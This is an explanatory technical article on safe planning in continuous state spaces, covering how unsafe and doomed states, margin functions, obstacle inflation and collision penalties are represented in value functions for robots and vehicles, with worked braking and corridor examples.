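# Representing unsafe and infeasible regions in value functions for safe planning in continuous state spaces

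## Planning with a value function in continuous space

A value function assigns each state of a system a number, usually the total reward the system can expect to collect from there. Engineers compute value functions for robots and vehicles because a good one makes decisions simple. In each state, the robot takes the action with the best expected outcome according to the function. Safe planning also requires that the robot never enter certain states, such as positions inside a wall. The planner has to represent these states in the value function, or in constraints on it, accurately enough that the robot avoids them even when its wheels slip. This is hard in a continuous state space, where position and heading can take any value in a range, because no computer can store a separate number for every state.

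### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. A small wheeled robot is enough to show its parts. The *state* $s$ is whatever describes the robot at one moment, here its position and heading, $(x, y, \theta)$. The *action* $a$ is a pair of commands, a forward speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Boundary-Aware Value Function Generation for Safe Stochastic Motion Planning*, simulate such a robot in time steps $\Delta t$ of 0.05 seconds, with random noise $\epsilon$ on the commands:

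$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (v+\epsilon)\,\Delta t\cos\theta_t,\qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + (v+\epsilon)\,\Delta t\sin\theta_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (\omega+\epsilon)\,\Delta t$$

At 1 m/s the robot moves about 5 cm per step, but rarely exactly 5 cm. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ therefore determines only a probability distribution over the next state $s'$, written $p(s' \mid s, a)$. The Markov assumption is that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, and it determines what the state must include. Position alone is not enough, because the next position also depends on which way the robot is facing. For a heavier vehicle that cannot stop at once, the state would also have to include speed.

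The *reward* $R(s,a)$ is a number the designer assigns to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The simplest choice is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step the robot needs to reach it. This keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no fixed end, and it favours short routes. In Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17.

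(Discounting shrinks distant disasters in the same way. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of 0.05 seconds, a penalty for a collision three seconds ahead counts for less than 5% of the same penalty now.)

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. Noise pushes the robot off any planned path within a few steps, but a policy still gives an action wherever the robot ends up.

### The task value function and the Bellman equation

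The *task value function* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state when the robot follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,\pi(s_t)) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Nobody has to add up infinitely many terms to find it. The sum from now on equals the reward of this step plus $\gamma$ times the sum from the next state on, which gives the *Bellman equation*. For the best possible policy it reads

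$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left\{R(s,a) + \gamma\int p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\,ds'\right\}$$

The maximizing action is the best action in $s$, so a robot with $V^*$ and a model of its own motion can act optimally by looking one step ahead.

Murphy's overview includes an example of a corridor with three cells in a row. Beyond cell 3 is the goal, which gives a reward of 1 on entry, and beyond cell 1 is a dead end, which can be thought of as a pit and gives no reward. Entering either one ends the run. The robot moves one cell per step in the direction it chooses, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving towards the goal has a value of 1 from cell 3, $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ from cell 2, and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ from cell 1.

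| Cell | Move towards the pit | Move towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

The larger entry in each row is the cell's value, and its column gives the action to take. In all three cells, the robot should head for the goal.

If the robot slips, so that one move in ten goes the wrong way, solving the Bellman equation again gives 0.69, 0.85 and 0.98 for cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 1 loses the most value because a single slip there ends in the pit. The pit thus lowers the value of nearby cells even though it carries no penalty. But standing still forever also has a value of 0, so these rewards don't distinguish between falling into the pit and never reaching the goal. A designer who thinks falling in is much worse has to add that preference to the problem.

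*Value iteration* is one of two standard algorithms for solving the Bellman equation when the number of states is finite. It starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state. In the corridor without slips, starting from zeros, the values of cells 1 to 3 become (0, 0, 1), then (0, 0.9, 1), then (0.81, 0.9, 1), and then stop changing. Each sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so halving it takes at most seven sweeps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

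*Policy iteration* starts from a complete policy instead. It computes the exact value of that policy by solving one linear equation per state, then switches each state to the action that now looks best. It repeats these steps until no action changes. If the corridor robot starts with the policy "always towards the pit", the first round corrects cell 3, the second cell 2 and the third cell 1. The procedure must stop because every round improves the policy, and three cells with two actions each allow only eight policies.

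### Why continuous states force an approximation

Both algorithms go through the states one by one. Continuous states can't be enumerated this way, and *Kernel-based diffusion approximated Markov decision processes for autonomous navigation and control* (2021) points out that storing and evaluating the value function at every state becomes intractable.

Dividing the space into cells makes the list finite again, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a hundred cells per axis, the wheeled robot needs a million cells, or a hundred million once speed is added to the state, and a system with six state variables needs $10^{12}$. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit for grid computations of a related safety function at six dimensions.

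The alternative is a formula with a manageable number of adjustable weights, for example

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

where the $\phi_i$ are fixed shapes such as the cells of a grid, smooth bumps or simple pieces on a mesh. A neural network does the same job with a more flexible formula. In each case the planner fits the weights at a finite sample of states, and the formula fills in the rest.

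Fitting a value function can fail even without obstacles, because each round of value iteration takes the previous round's fitted values as input. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1994), Boyan and Moore tested value iteration on a square room with the goal in one corner, where the true cost of reaching the goal was a linear function of position. A quadratic can represent a linear function exactly, but value iteration with a quadratic fit still diverged. The functions in the intermediate rounds were not linear, and the fit underestimated the cost in the corner opposite the goal. The next round used these low estimates and reduced them further, until the policy led away from the goal. Value iteration also diverged when Boyan and Moore added two puddles that raised the cost of crossing them and used a much more local fitting method, which could match the true function almost perfectly.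 A fitting method therefore has to handle the functions in the intermediate rounds as well as the final one.

### Why the border of an obstacle is the hard place

On open floor, states a few centimetres apart usually have similar values, so averaging over neighbours introduces little error. This stops being true at a wall, where the robot can still reach the goal from one side but has already crashed on the other.

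The value can also jump inside the free region. *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022) gives a condition that guarantees the value is continuous over the whole allowed region: at every point of the border, some action must drive the system straight back into the region. When the wheeled robot touches a wall and faces along it, it has to turn before it can move away, so it fails this condition and its value may jump. Weaker conditions exist for some systems of this kind. A fast car near a wall is a clearer example of a jump. At a short distance it can still brake in time, but slightly closer it is in a doomed state, meaning that every possible sequence of actions ends in a crash.

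*Optimal Switching in Finite Horizon under State Constraints* (2014) gives an example in which the constraint alone makes the value function jump. The reward does not depend on position. If one coordinate is at least as large as the time remaining, the system can run to the end without intervention, but just below that threshold the operator must order a switch to keep the system within its limits. The value jumps along this threshold, well inside the allowed region.

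What smoothing does to such a jump is easy to calculate. Take a wall 20 cm thick. In front of it the true value is 0.3, because the way round is long (about 120 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, with a reward of 1 at the goal). Behind it the goal is some ten steps away and the value is 0.9. Inside the wall the value is 0. Now replace the value at each point by an average over its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm:

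| Position | True value | Smoothed value |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the wall | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 10 cm in front of the wall | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Middle of the wall | 0 | 0.37 |
| 10 cm behind the wall | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Suppose the robot stands 10 cm in front of the wall and can move 20 cm in either direction. The smoothed value is higher for driving into the wall (0.37) than for backing off (0.29) or staying put (0.27), because smoothing has spread high values from the far side of the wall. Xu and colleagues state that the value function should not increase towards the border of an obstacle, and the smoothed values violate this requirement.

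Real fitting methods do not simply average the true function, so the table is only an illustration, but its lengths are realistic. The simulated obstacles of Xu and colleagues are 20 cm squares, and their comparison method uses bell-shaped kernels with a length scale of 20 cm in position. On maps where obstacles filled a quarter of the squares, the kernel policy collided in 42% of runs, while a policy built on finite elements that followed the obstacle borders never collided. Narrower kernels would have kept the border sharper but limited how far the goal's reward spreads across the map, and the parameter search selected the wide ones. Blur cannot be the only cause of collisions, because a plain grid, which does no smoothing of this kind, collided in 23% of runs on the same maps.

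A neural network made from the usual building blocks is a continuous function, so it can be steep at a border but cannot jump. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) therefore proves that its target function is continuous before training a network to learn it.

Steep parts of a value function are also hard to learn, because training fits the smooth parts first. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) trained a four-layer network directly on the correct values of a rapidly varying value function. After 400 passes through the data, the network still missed much of the detail. Tripling the depth did not fix this, but training for 2,000 passes did, as did first feeding the state through sine waves of many frequencies. Their test problem had one state variable and no obstacles, so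 it provides no direct evidence about collision rates, but a wall is the kind of sharp feature that a network learns late.

Newer architectures have not removed the difficulty. *One for All* (2026) reports that a fully trained transformer still had Bellman errors of around 10, on values of around 100, in a simulated pick-and-place task with a highly discontinuous value function. Rescaling the rewards can reduce the problem.

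### Four questions, in order

When a robot hits a wall while following a plan, the collision penalty may have been too small, the network may have smoothed away the wall in the value function, or the map may have ignored the robot's width. These faults need different repairs, so it helps to settle four questions separately and in this order: what counts as a collision, how to express the prohibition, how to store the value function, and how to check that the result is safe. Saying "we trained a network with a collision penalty" answers only the second and third. The order matters because a later step can rarely correct an earlier mistake.

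1. Which states must the robot avoid? The starting point is the failure set, the states that it must never enter. The doomed states around that set have to be found as well.
2. How does the prohibition enter the mathematics? It can be a penalty in the reward, a separate function for the worst-case margin or for the probability of staying safe, a constraint on the policy, or a condition that a differential equation must satisfy at the border.
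3. How does the computer store the function? A sharp prohibition is of little use if the stored formula smears it over the neighbouring 20 cm.
4. How does anyone check the result? A count of crashes in simulation covers only the situations that somebody simulated. A proof covers every state it mentions, provided that the model of the robot's motion is right.

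## Marking which states must be avoided

Engineers use the word "infeasible" for two kinds of state. In the first, the vehicle is somewhere it must not be, with part of it inside a wall, or is driving above a speed limit. In the second, the vehicle is still on open floor, but no action will keep it from hitting a wall. A map and the vehicle's dimensions are enough to find the forbidden places. Finding the states where a collision is unavoidable also requires a model of how the vehicle moves, and a planner without one gives little or no warning before a crash.

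### From a map to a margin function

Designers usually describe the failure set $F$ with a *margin function* $\ell$, which is negative inside the set and positive outside it:

$$F = \{\,s : \ell(s) < 0\,\}$$

A margin of exactly zero counts as allowed here, as it does in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a dissertation on keeping robots safe among obstacles they have not seen before.

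For obstacles, the usual margin is the *signed distance*. If the obstacles occupy the region $A$, the signed distance of a point $y$ is

$$\mathrm{sd}_A(y) = \mathrm{dist}(y, A) - \mathrm{dist}(y, \text{outside of } A)$$

A point 0.5 m from a wall has a signed distance of 0.5 m, and a point in the middle of a wall 0.2 m thick has a signed distance of −0.1 m. Most robots store their map as an occupancy grid, in which each cell is free or occupied, and an algorithm can convert the grid to signed distances in time proportional to the number of cells. A yes-or-no flag would define the same failure set, but an optimiser can use signed distances to determine how close the wall is and which direction leads away from it.

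(Papers disagree about the sign. Ganai and colleagues use a function that is zero in allowed states and positive in the failure set, while *OGM-CBF* (2024), a method for building safety constraints from occupancy grids, makes the distance positive on the safe side. It is worth checking before copying a formula.)

A robot is not a point, so the margin has to account for its size. For a circular robot of radius $r$ centred at $p(s)$, it is enough to subtract the radius:

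$$\ell(s) = \mathrm{sd}_A(p(s)) - r$$

This is *obstacle inflation*: thickening every obstacle by $r$ and then treating the robot as a point gives the same failure set. For any other shape, the margin is the smallest signed distance over all the points $R(s)$ that the robot's body covers:

$$\ell(s) = \min_{y \in R(s)} \mathrm{sd}_A(y)$$

A square robot with 60 cm sides has its centre 35 cm from a wall. When it faces the wall, its front reaches 30 cm from the centre and the margin is 5 cm. After a turn of 45 degrees, a corner reaches 42 cm and the margin is −7 cm. The robot therefore cannot turn on the spot there, and a map of positions alone cannot represent this. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (2026) uses the same construction with a robot's joint angles as the state, then traces the surface where the margin is zero.

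Practical software often mixes a prohibition with a preference. Nav2, a widely used navigation package for the Robot Operating System, assigns a lethal cost wherever an obstacle lies within the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, as Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* describes. For the square robot that circle has a radius of 30 cm. Beyond it, the Nav2 source code multiplies the cost by

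$$e^{-k(d - r_{\text{in}})}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $r_{\text{in}}$ the radius of the circle and $k$ a scaling factor, 10 by default. Ten centimetres further out, the factor is 0.37, and after 20 cm it is 0.14. This outer zone expresses a preference for keeping clear, and only the hard core belongs in the failure set. For the square robot, though, there is a band between 30 and 42 cm in which the heading decides whether it collides. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (2023) recommends using the cost at the outer edge of this band as a threshold. Below that cost a collision is impossible, and above it the planner has to check the whole outline.

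The grid adds errors of its own. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) inflated obstacles by 43 cm for a base measuring 60 by 60 cm, but over 2,454 simulated runs the robot's centre came within 36 cm of the border it was meant to respect. The paper attributes the gap partly to the grid, whose cells were about 5 cm wide, so a calculated inflation radius needs some extra margin. Grids can also create false gaps, because a path can pass diagonally between two occupied cells that touch at a corner. The simulator planner of *SuperNav-1.5* (2026), a robot navigation system, rejects a diagonal step if either of the cells beside it is blocked.

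### Unknown space, map edges and other limits

The designer has to decide how to treat map cells that no sensor has seen yet. Treating them as free is dangerous. *SuperNav-1.5* blocks them by default and inflates them along with the obstacles. It then clears a 20 cm disc around the robot's current position, which keeps the robot from starting inside a blocked region but would also erase any real obstacle within the disc.

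Blocking all unknown space hinders a robot that is meant to explore. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi et al., 2026) computes two signed distances for a small drone, one to the nearest obstacle and one to the nearest sizeable patch of unknown cells. The drone must stay at least 35 cm from both. Because the distances are separate, the software can relax the rule for unknown space where much remains unexplored without relaxing the rule for obstacles. The drone touched no obstacles in several indoor flights, but its top speed was only 0.2 m/s.

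The planner has no information beyond the edge of the map, so it should treat that edge like unknown space. Some robots must also stay within an assigned working area. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), a robot on a line must be able to stop before the end of its area and before any obstacle.

Limits on speed and heading are margins in other state variables. A speed limit gives $v_{\max} - v$, and a rule that the vehicle must point within an angle $\theta_{\max}$ of the lane gives $\theta_{\max} - |\theta|$. The state is allowed only if every margin is non-negative, so the combined margin is the smallest:

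$$\ell(s) = \min\{\,\ell_{\text{obstacle}}(s),\ \ell_{\text{unknown}}(s),\ v_{\max} - v,\ \theta_{\max} - |\theta|\,\}$$

The sign of this minimum is always right, but its size depends on the units. Suppose a car is 1.5 m from a wall and 0.5 m/s below the speed limit. The combined margin is 0.5, set by the speed limit. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 1.8, so the combined margin is 1.5, set by the wall. Any method that uses the size of the margin, for example to decide how early to intervene, will behave differently when the units change. The designer can reduce this problem by dividing each margin by a typical value. For robot arms, *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space* (2026) goes further and expresses every constraint as a distance in joint space, so that a margin of a given size means the same thing for all of them.

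### Doomed states and the viability kernel

Staying out of the failure set at each step is not enough, because the vehicle can still enter a doomed state. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, address this with viability theory, the mathematics of systems that have to stay within limits. The *viability kernel* $K$ is the set of states from which some policy avoids failure for ever:

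$$K = \{\,s_0 : \text{there is a policy with } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0\,\}$$

In the same notation, the doomed states are

$$D = \{\,s_0 \notin F : \text{under every policy, } s_t \in F \text{ for some } t\,\}$$

Every state is in exactly one of $F$, $D$ and $K$. A vehicle inside the kernel can stay there indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. The kernel is the largest set of states that is safe in this sense. These definitions assume that each action has a predictable result. If motion is random, the kernel must be defined using a probability. For example, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a high probability of avoiding failure over a limited time.

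*A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) gives an example of a spaceship with five states. State 5 is a crash, and it is unavoidable from state 4 because every action there eventually leads to it. States 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel, although a ship in state 3 can never get back to 1 or 2. Viability does not guarantee that a system can finish a task. For example, a robot locked in an empty room is viable even if its task is outside the room.

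The kernel also describes what the best possible policy could achieve, and an actual policy may do worse. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to brake a simulated car in front of an obstacle. After 10 training iterations, the network kept the car safe only when it started in a small part of the kernel. After 10,000, the network came close to what an optimising controller achieved.

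Papers use different names for these sets and differ on whether the sets include the failure set itself. For example, *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (Singh, Feng and Bansal, 2024) describes the states in a backward reachable tube as doomed to fail, but its definition also includes states that have already failed.

| Term | States it covers | Used by |
|---|---|---|
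| Inevitable collision states | $D$ | Derajić |
| Unviability kernel | $D$ and $F$ | Massiani and colleagues |
| Backward reachable tube | $D$ and $F$, or only the states that fail within a chosen time | Singh and colleagues |
| Infeasible region or set | $D$ and $F$ | Yang and colleagues |
| Maximal safe set | $K$ | Derajić |

Even the word "safe" does not always mean that failure can be avoided. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* calls every state outside the failure set safe, but notes that some of these states inevitably lead to failure.

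### The braking example

For a car driving straight at a wide wall, the border of the kernel is simple enough to work out by hand. The state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$ towards it, and the margin function is just $\ell = d$. Under full braking with deceleration $a$, the speed after $t$ seconds is $v - at$. The car stops after $v/a$ seconds, having covered

$$\int_0^{v/a} (v - at)\,dt = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

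No other action stops it sooner, so a car moving towards the wall is in the kernel exactly when $d \ge v^2/(2a)$.

With a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 10 m. At 8 m from the wall it is outside the failure set, with a comfortable-looking margin of 8 m, and it is doomed. If it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at $\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 5 \times 8} \approx 4.5$ m/s. The sketch below marks doomed states with # and states from which the car can still stop with a dot:

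```
speed
(m/s)
20.0  ###################.
17.5  ###############.....
15.0  ###########.........
12.5  #######.............
10.0  ####................
 7.5  ##..................
 5.0  #...................
 2.5  ....................
         10   20   30   40   distance to the wall (m)
```

The border of the doomed region is a parabola, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance needed to stop. The region almost disappears at walking pace. Even decelerating at only 1 m/s², Paudel and colleagues' drone would stop from its top speed within 2 cm, so a fixed distance of 35 cm is enough to protect it.

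A reaction delay of $\tau$ seconds adds the distance the car covers before it begins to brake, and a slippery road reduces $a$:

$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

| Speed | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Dry, 0.5 s delay | Slippery road (2 m/s²) | Slippery, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 5 m | 6.3 m | 8.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m | 25 m | 30 m |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 30 m | 56 m | 64 m |
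| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 100 m | 110 m |

The map is the same in all four cases, but at 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, the car is in the kernel only on a dry road with instant brakes. In the other three cases, it cannot avoid hitting the wall.

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* also allows for the robot accelerating before it reacts and for an obstacle moving towards it. If the car speeds up by 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, it starts to brake at 11 m/s and needs 17.4 m in total to stop. If the obstacle also approaches at 1 m/s in the meantime, the required distance rises to about 20 m, twice the original figure.

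The formula for distance travelled while braking, $vt - at^2/2$, is valid only until the robot stops. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² and its controller checks its position every half second. At $t = 0.5$ the formula gives −12.5 cm, as if the robot had rolled backwards. The robot actually stopped after 10 cm, so if there was a wall 5 cm ahead, the check misses the collision. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) identifies this problem and avoids it by using the full stopping distance whenever the robot would stop before the next check.

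Whether a state is doomed also depends on how far the car can steer. Ignoring steering delay, a car with 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration could move 1.6 m to the side in the 0.8 seconds it takes to cover 8 m at 10 m/s. It is doomed if the obstacle is a wide wall, but it could still avoid a post. *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014) calls states from which a robot can stop without colliding "brake safe", and notes that requiring brake safety is more conservative than avoiding inevitable collisions. A designer who marks the braking border everywhere gives up some usable states in exchange for a much simpler rule.

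A buffer based only on a robot's speed towards a wall can be too small when the robot approaches at an angle. For robots with limited acceleration, *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (2022) adds a buffer of $v_n^2/(2a)$ to each border, where $v_n$ is the speed directly towards the border and $a$ is the maximum acceleration. If $a$ is 5 m/s², a robot moving at 10 m/s and at 30 degrees to the wall has a $v_n$ of 5 m/s and a buffer of 2.5 m. That is enough for a robot that can accelerate directly away from the wall at the full 5 m/s². A car that brakes at the same rate in a straight line travels 10 m and gets 5 m closer to the wall, so it needs twice the buffer.

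A state can be doomed even without an obstacle. A car at 20 m/s needs $(20^2 - 10^2)/(2 \times 5) = 30$ m to slow to 10 m/s, so if a 10 m/s zone begins 25 m ahead, it will inevitably break the limit. Unknown space also has a doomed region in front of it. Derajić's condition for driving with limited sensors is that the robot must never be in a state from which it could not avoid an obstacle it has yet to see. With a sensor range of 20 m, a half-second delay and 5 m/s² of braking, this condition caps the car's speed at about 11.9 m/s regardless of the planner, though a longer sensor range would raise the cap.

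### What happens if the planner knows only the obstacle

Many planners predict the motion a short time ahead, check that no predicted state is in the failure set, carry out the first action and repeat. Suppose such a planner controls the car from the example, predicts half a second ahead and brakes only when the check would otherwise fail. At 10 m/s the car covers 5 m in half a second, so the planner does not brake until the wall is 5 m away. A collision has been unavoidable since the car passed the 10 m mark, and full braking from 5 m still leaves an impact speed of 7.1 m/s.

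The planner reports no problem at that point, because under full braking the car would cover 4.4 m in the next half second and every predicted state would stay out of the wall. Its optimisation problem becomes infeasible only when the wall is less than 4.4 m away, about half a second before impact.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in their braking task, with a stronger braking limit of 10 m/s², steps of 0.1 seconds and a controller that minimised braking effort. With short horizons, some runs crashed from states inside the kernel, where earlier braking would have saved the car. The controller also found solutions in states where a crash was already unavoidable. A short horizon therefore makes the set of states that look solvable too large and the set that the controller keeps safe too small. With a horizon of ten steps, both sets nearly matched the kernel. This makes sense because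 ten steps last one second, which is how long a car at 10 m/s needs to stop at that deceleration.

Looking further ahead works but takes more computation for every decision. The alternative is to give the planner the border of the kernel and require the last predicted state to lie inside the kernel. For the car, this means replacing $d \ge 0$ with $d \ge v^2/(2a)$ at the end of the plan. Half a second of prediction is then enough if the braking model is right. For most vehicles, nobody can write the border as a formula like this, so a computer has to approximate it.

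### Inflating too much

A designer who is unsure about braking, localisation or the map can always inflate the obstacles further. In open space this has little effect on the available routes. In a corridor 80 cm wide, the square robot has 10 cm to spare on each side, but inflating both walls by its half-diagonal of 42 cm closes the corridor, leaving the robot no route even though it would fit.

*Robot localization in a mapped environment using Adaptive Monte Carlo algorithm* (2025) reports that, in simulation, the larger of two robots sometimes froze while looking for another route because the inflated obstacles left it too little room. It did considerably better with a smaller inflation radius. This was an informal comparison on one robot, but the mechanism is clear enough.

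*Using Lidar Intensity for Robot Navigation* (2023) keeps narrow passages open by inflating obstacles mostly in the direction opposite to the robot's goal and only slightly in the others. The forbidden region therefore depends on the goal, so a spot that is blocked on the way out can be open on the way back. This kind of inflation is better treated as a driving preference than as a failure set.

A cleaner fix is to compute the margin from the robot's actual square outline instead of a circle. The robot can then use the 80 cm corridor as long as its heading stays within about 25 degrees of the corridor's direction. This adds a state variable, since the planner must treat heading as part of the obstacle map. Inflating obstacles according to speed helps for the same reason, because a buffer wide enough for 10 m/s closes passages that the vehicle could take safely at 1 m/s.

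It also helps if the planner distinguishes "no route exists" from "no route found yet". *SuperNav-1.5* returns an "unreachable" status when its search runs out of cells to try. If that status appears at a doorway the robot visibly fits through, the inflation radius is the first thing to check.

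## Penalising entry into the unsafe region

The simplest way to put the failure set into a value function is to change the rewards. The designer subtracts a penalty $p$ when a run enters the failure set, and makes the set *absorbing*, so that the run stays there and collects no more reward. Nothing else in the problem changes, so any algorithm that maximises a discounted sum of rewards still works. The designer doesn't have to mark the doomed states, because the Bellman equation carries the penalty back from the failure set to the states that inevitably lead there.

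If $p$ is too small, entering the unsafe region can be optimal, and a better optimiser would only find that policy faster. Suppose the corridor robot incurs a running cost of 1 per step, with no discounting and no reward at the goal. From cell 1, the total cost is 3 for reaching the goal and $1 + p$ for driving into the pit. If $p$ is less than 2, the optimal policy in cell 1 is to drive into the pit, because that ends the running costs sooner.

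Slipping raises the threshold. If one move in ten goes the wrong way, the optimal policy changes at $p \approx 2.47$. Starting from cell 1, the optimal policy for $p = 2.4$ ends in the pit in 91% of runs, compared with 11% for $p = 2.5$. Raising $p$ further does not reduce the 11%, which comes from slips that no policy can prevent. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar chain of states to show that penalties that are too small can give unsafe policies and penalties that are too large can slow learning.

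### How large a penalty is enough

For systems without noise, Massiani and colleagues derive a penalty that is always large enough. They call the penalised value function $V_p$ a *safe value function* if every policy that is optimal for it stays in the viability kernel $K$ and collects as much reward as any safe policy could. The definition covers every optimal policy because a planner may return either policy if a safe one and a fatal one tie for the best value.

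The derivation starts with a vehicle in the kernel that can either stay inside or leave. Leaving pays at most $R_{\text{out}}$ for that step and puts the vehicle in a doomed or failed state. Staying pays at least $R_{\text{in}}$ and keeps it in a viable state. An optimal policy never leaves if even the best way out is worth less than the worst way of staying:

$$R_{\text{out}} + \gamma \sup_{D \cup F} V_p \;<\; R_{\text{in}} + \gamma \inf_{K} V$$

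Here $V$ is the value under the best safe policy. It doesn't depend on $p$, since a safe policy never pays the penalty.

The next step is to limit how attractive a doomed state can be. Suppose that no policy can put off failure for more than $T_f$ steps after the vehicle becomes doomed. If each step there pays at most $R_D$, then

$$\sup_{D \cup F} V_p \;\le\; R_D\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

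The first term is the most the vehicle can collect before failure ends the run, and the second is the penalty, discounted because it arrives late. Raising $p$ pushes the right-hand side down without limit, so some finite penalty must satisfy the condition. Substituting one inequality into the other gives it:

$$p^* = \left[R_D\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}}-R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - \inf_K V\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}$$

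Every penalty above $p^*$ produces a safe value function. A smaller one may also work, because the derivation assumes the worst at each step.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the worst viable state has a value of 0. Then $R_D = R_{\text{out}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{in}} = \inf_K V = 0$, and the formula simplifies to

$$p^* = \frac{\gamma^{-(T_f+1)} - \gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T_f = 20$, this is $(1.235 - 0.99)/0.01 \approx 24.5$. Other combinations give:

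| Steps to failure $T_f$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 22.2 | 24.5 | 82.4 |
| 50 | 53.3 | 68.0 | 2,147 |
| 100 | 107 | 177 | 418,000 |

With almost no discounting, $p^*$ is close to $T_f + 2$, the most reward the vehicle could collect by leaving the kernel: 1 for the step out and 1 for each of up to $T_f + 1$ steps after it. The exponential growth comes from the delay before the penalty. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty 50 steps away is discounted to 0.5% of its size, so it has to be 194 times as large as an immediate one to have the same effect. The required penalty roughly doubles with every seven further steps of delay at $\gamma = 0.9$, and with every 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

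The penalty needed therefore also depends on the length of the time step, so a penalty that works at one step length may not work at another. A car that drives at up to 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² crashes within two seconds of becoming doomed, which is 40 steps of 0.05 seconds. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $p^*$ is 145. Halving the time step to make the simulation more accurate, without changing $\gamma$, doubles $T_f$ to 80 and raises $p^*$ to 1,256. Replacing $\gamma$ with its square root, so that a second of delay is discounted as much as before, brings $p^*$ down to 277. This is still nearly double the original value because the car now collects twice as many rewards per second.

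A designer who knows roughly where failure becomes inevitable can avoid the delay by ending the run there. Applying the penalty as soon as the vehicle leaves the kernel makes $T_f$ equal to 0 and lowers the penalty requirement for $\gamma = 0.9$ from 2,147 to 2.1. Massiani and colleagues connect this with the engineering rule "fail fast", which they take to mean that if one bad state inevitably leads to another, the first should be penalised. For the braking car, this means applying the penalty when $d < v^2/(2a)$ instead of waiting for the impact.

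### How the task's own rewards change the answer

Adding the same constant to every reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but not with an absorbing failure set, because a crash ends the stream of rewards. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward in the example, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, $p^*$ rises from 24.5 to 123.5 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T_f = 20$. The increase of 99 is the discounted sum of the subtracted 1s that a crash now avoids.

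Massiani and colleagues compared several rewards on a simulated satellite with a radial thruster. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided its two state variables, distance and radial speed, into a grid of 401 by 301 cells, set $\gamma = 0.6$ and computed the value function for each reward by value iteration.

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | Anything above 0 |
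| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a cost for thrust | 136 |

A satellite that passes through the target distance too fast to stop is doomed, but the reward in the middle row still credits it for getting there. With a penalty of 1, some doomed states were worth more than some viable ones. In the last row, viable satellites keep receiving negative rewards that failure would end. The simple reward in the top row has neither problem, because only a satellite that can survive reaches the target orbit and stays there. Many designers add intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but an easily missed drawback is that these rewards can make doomed states worth more than viable ones.

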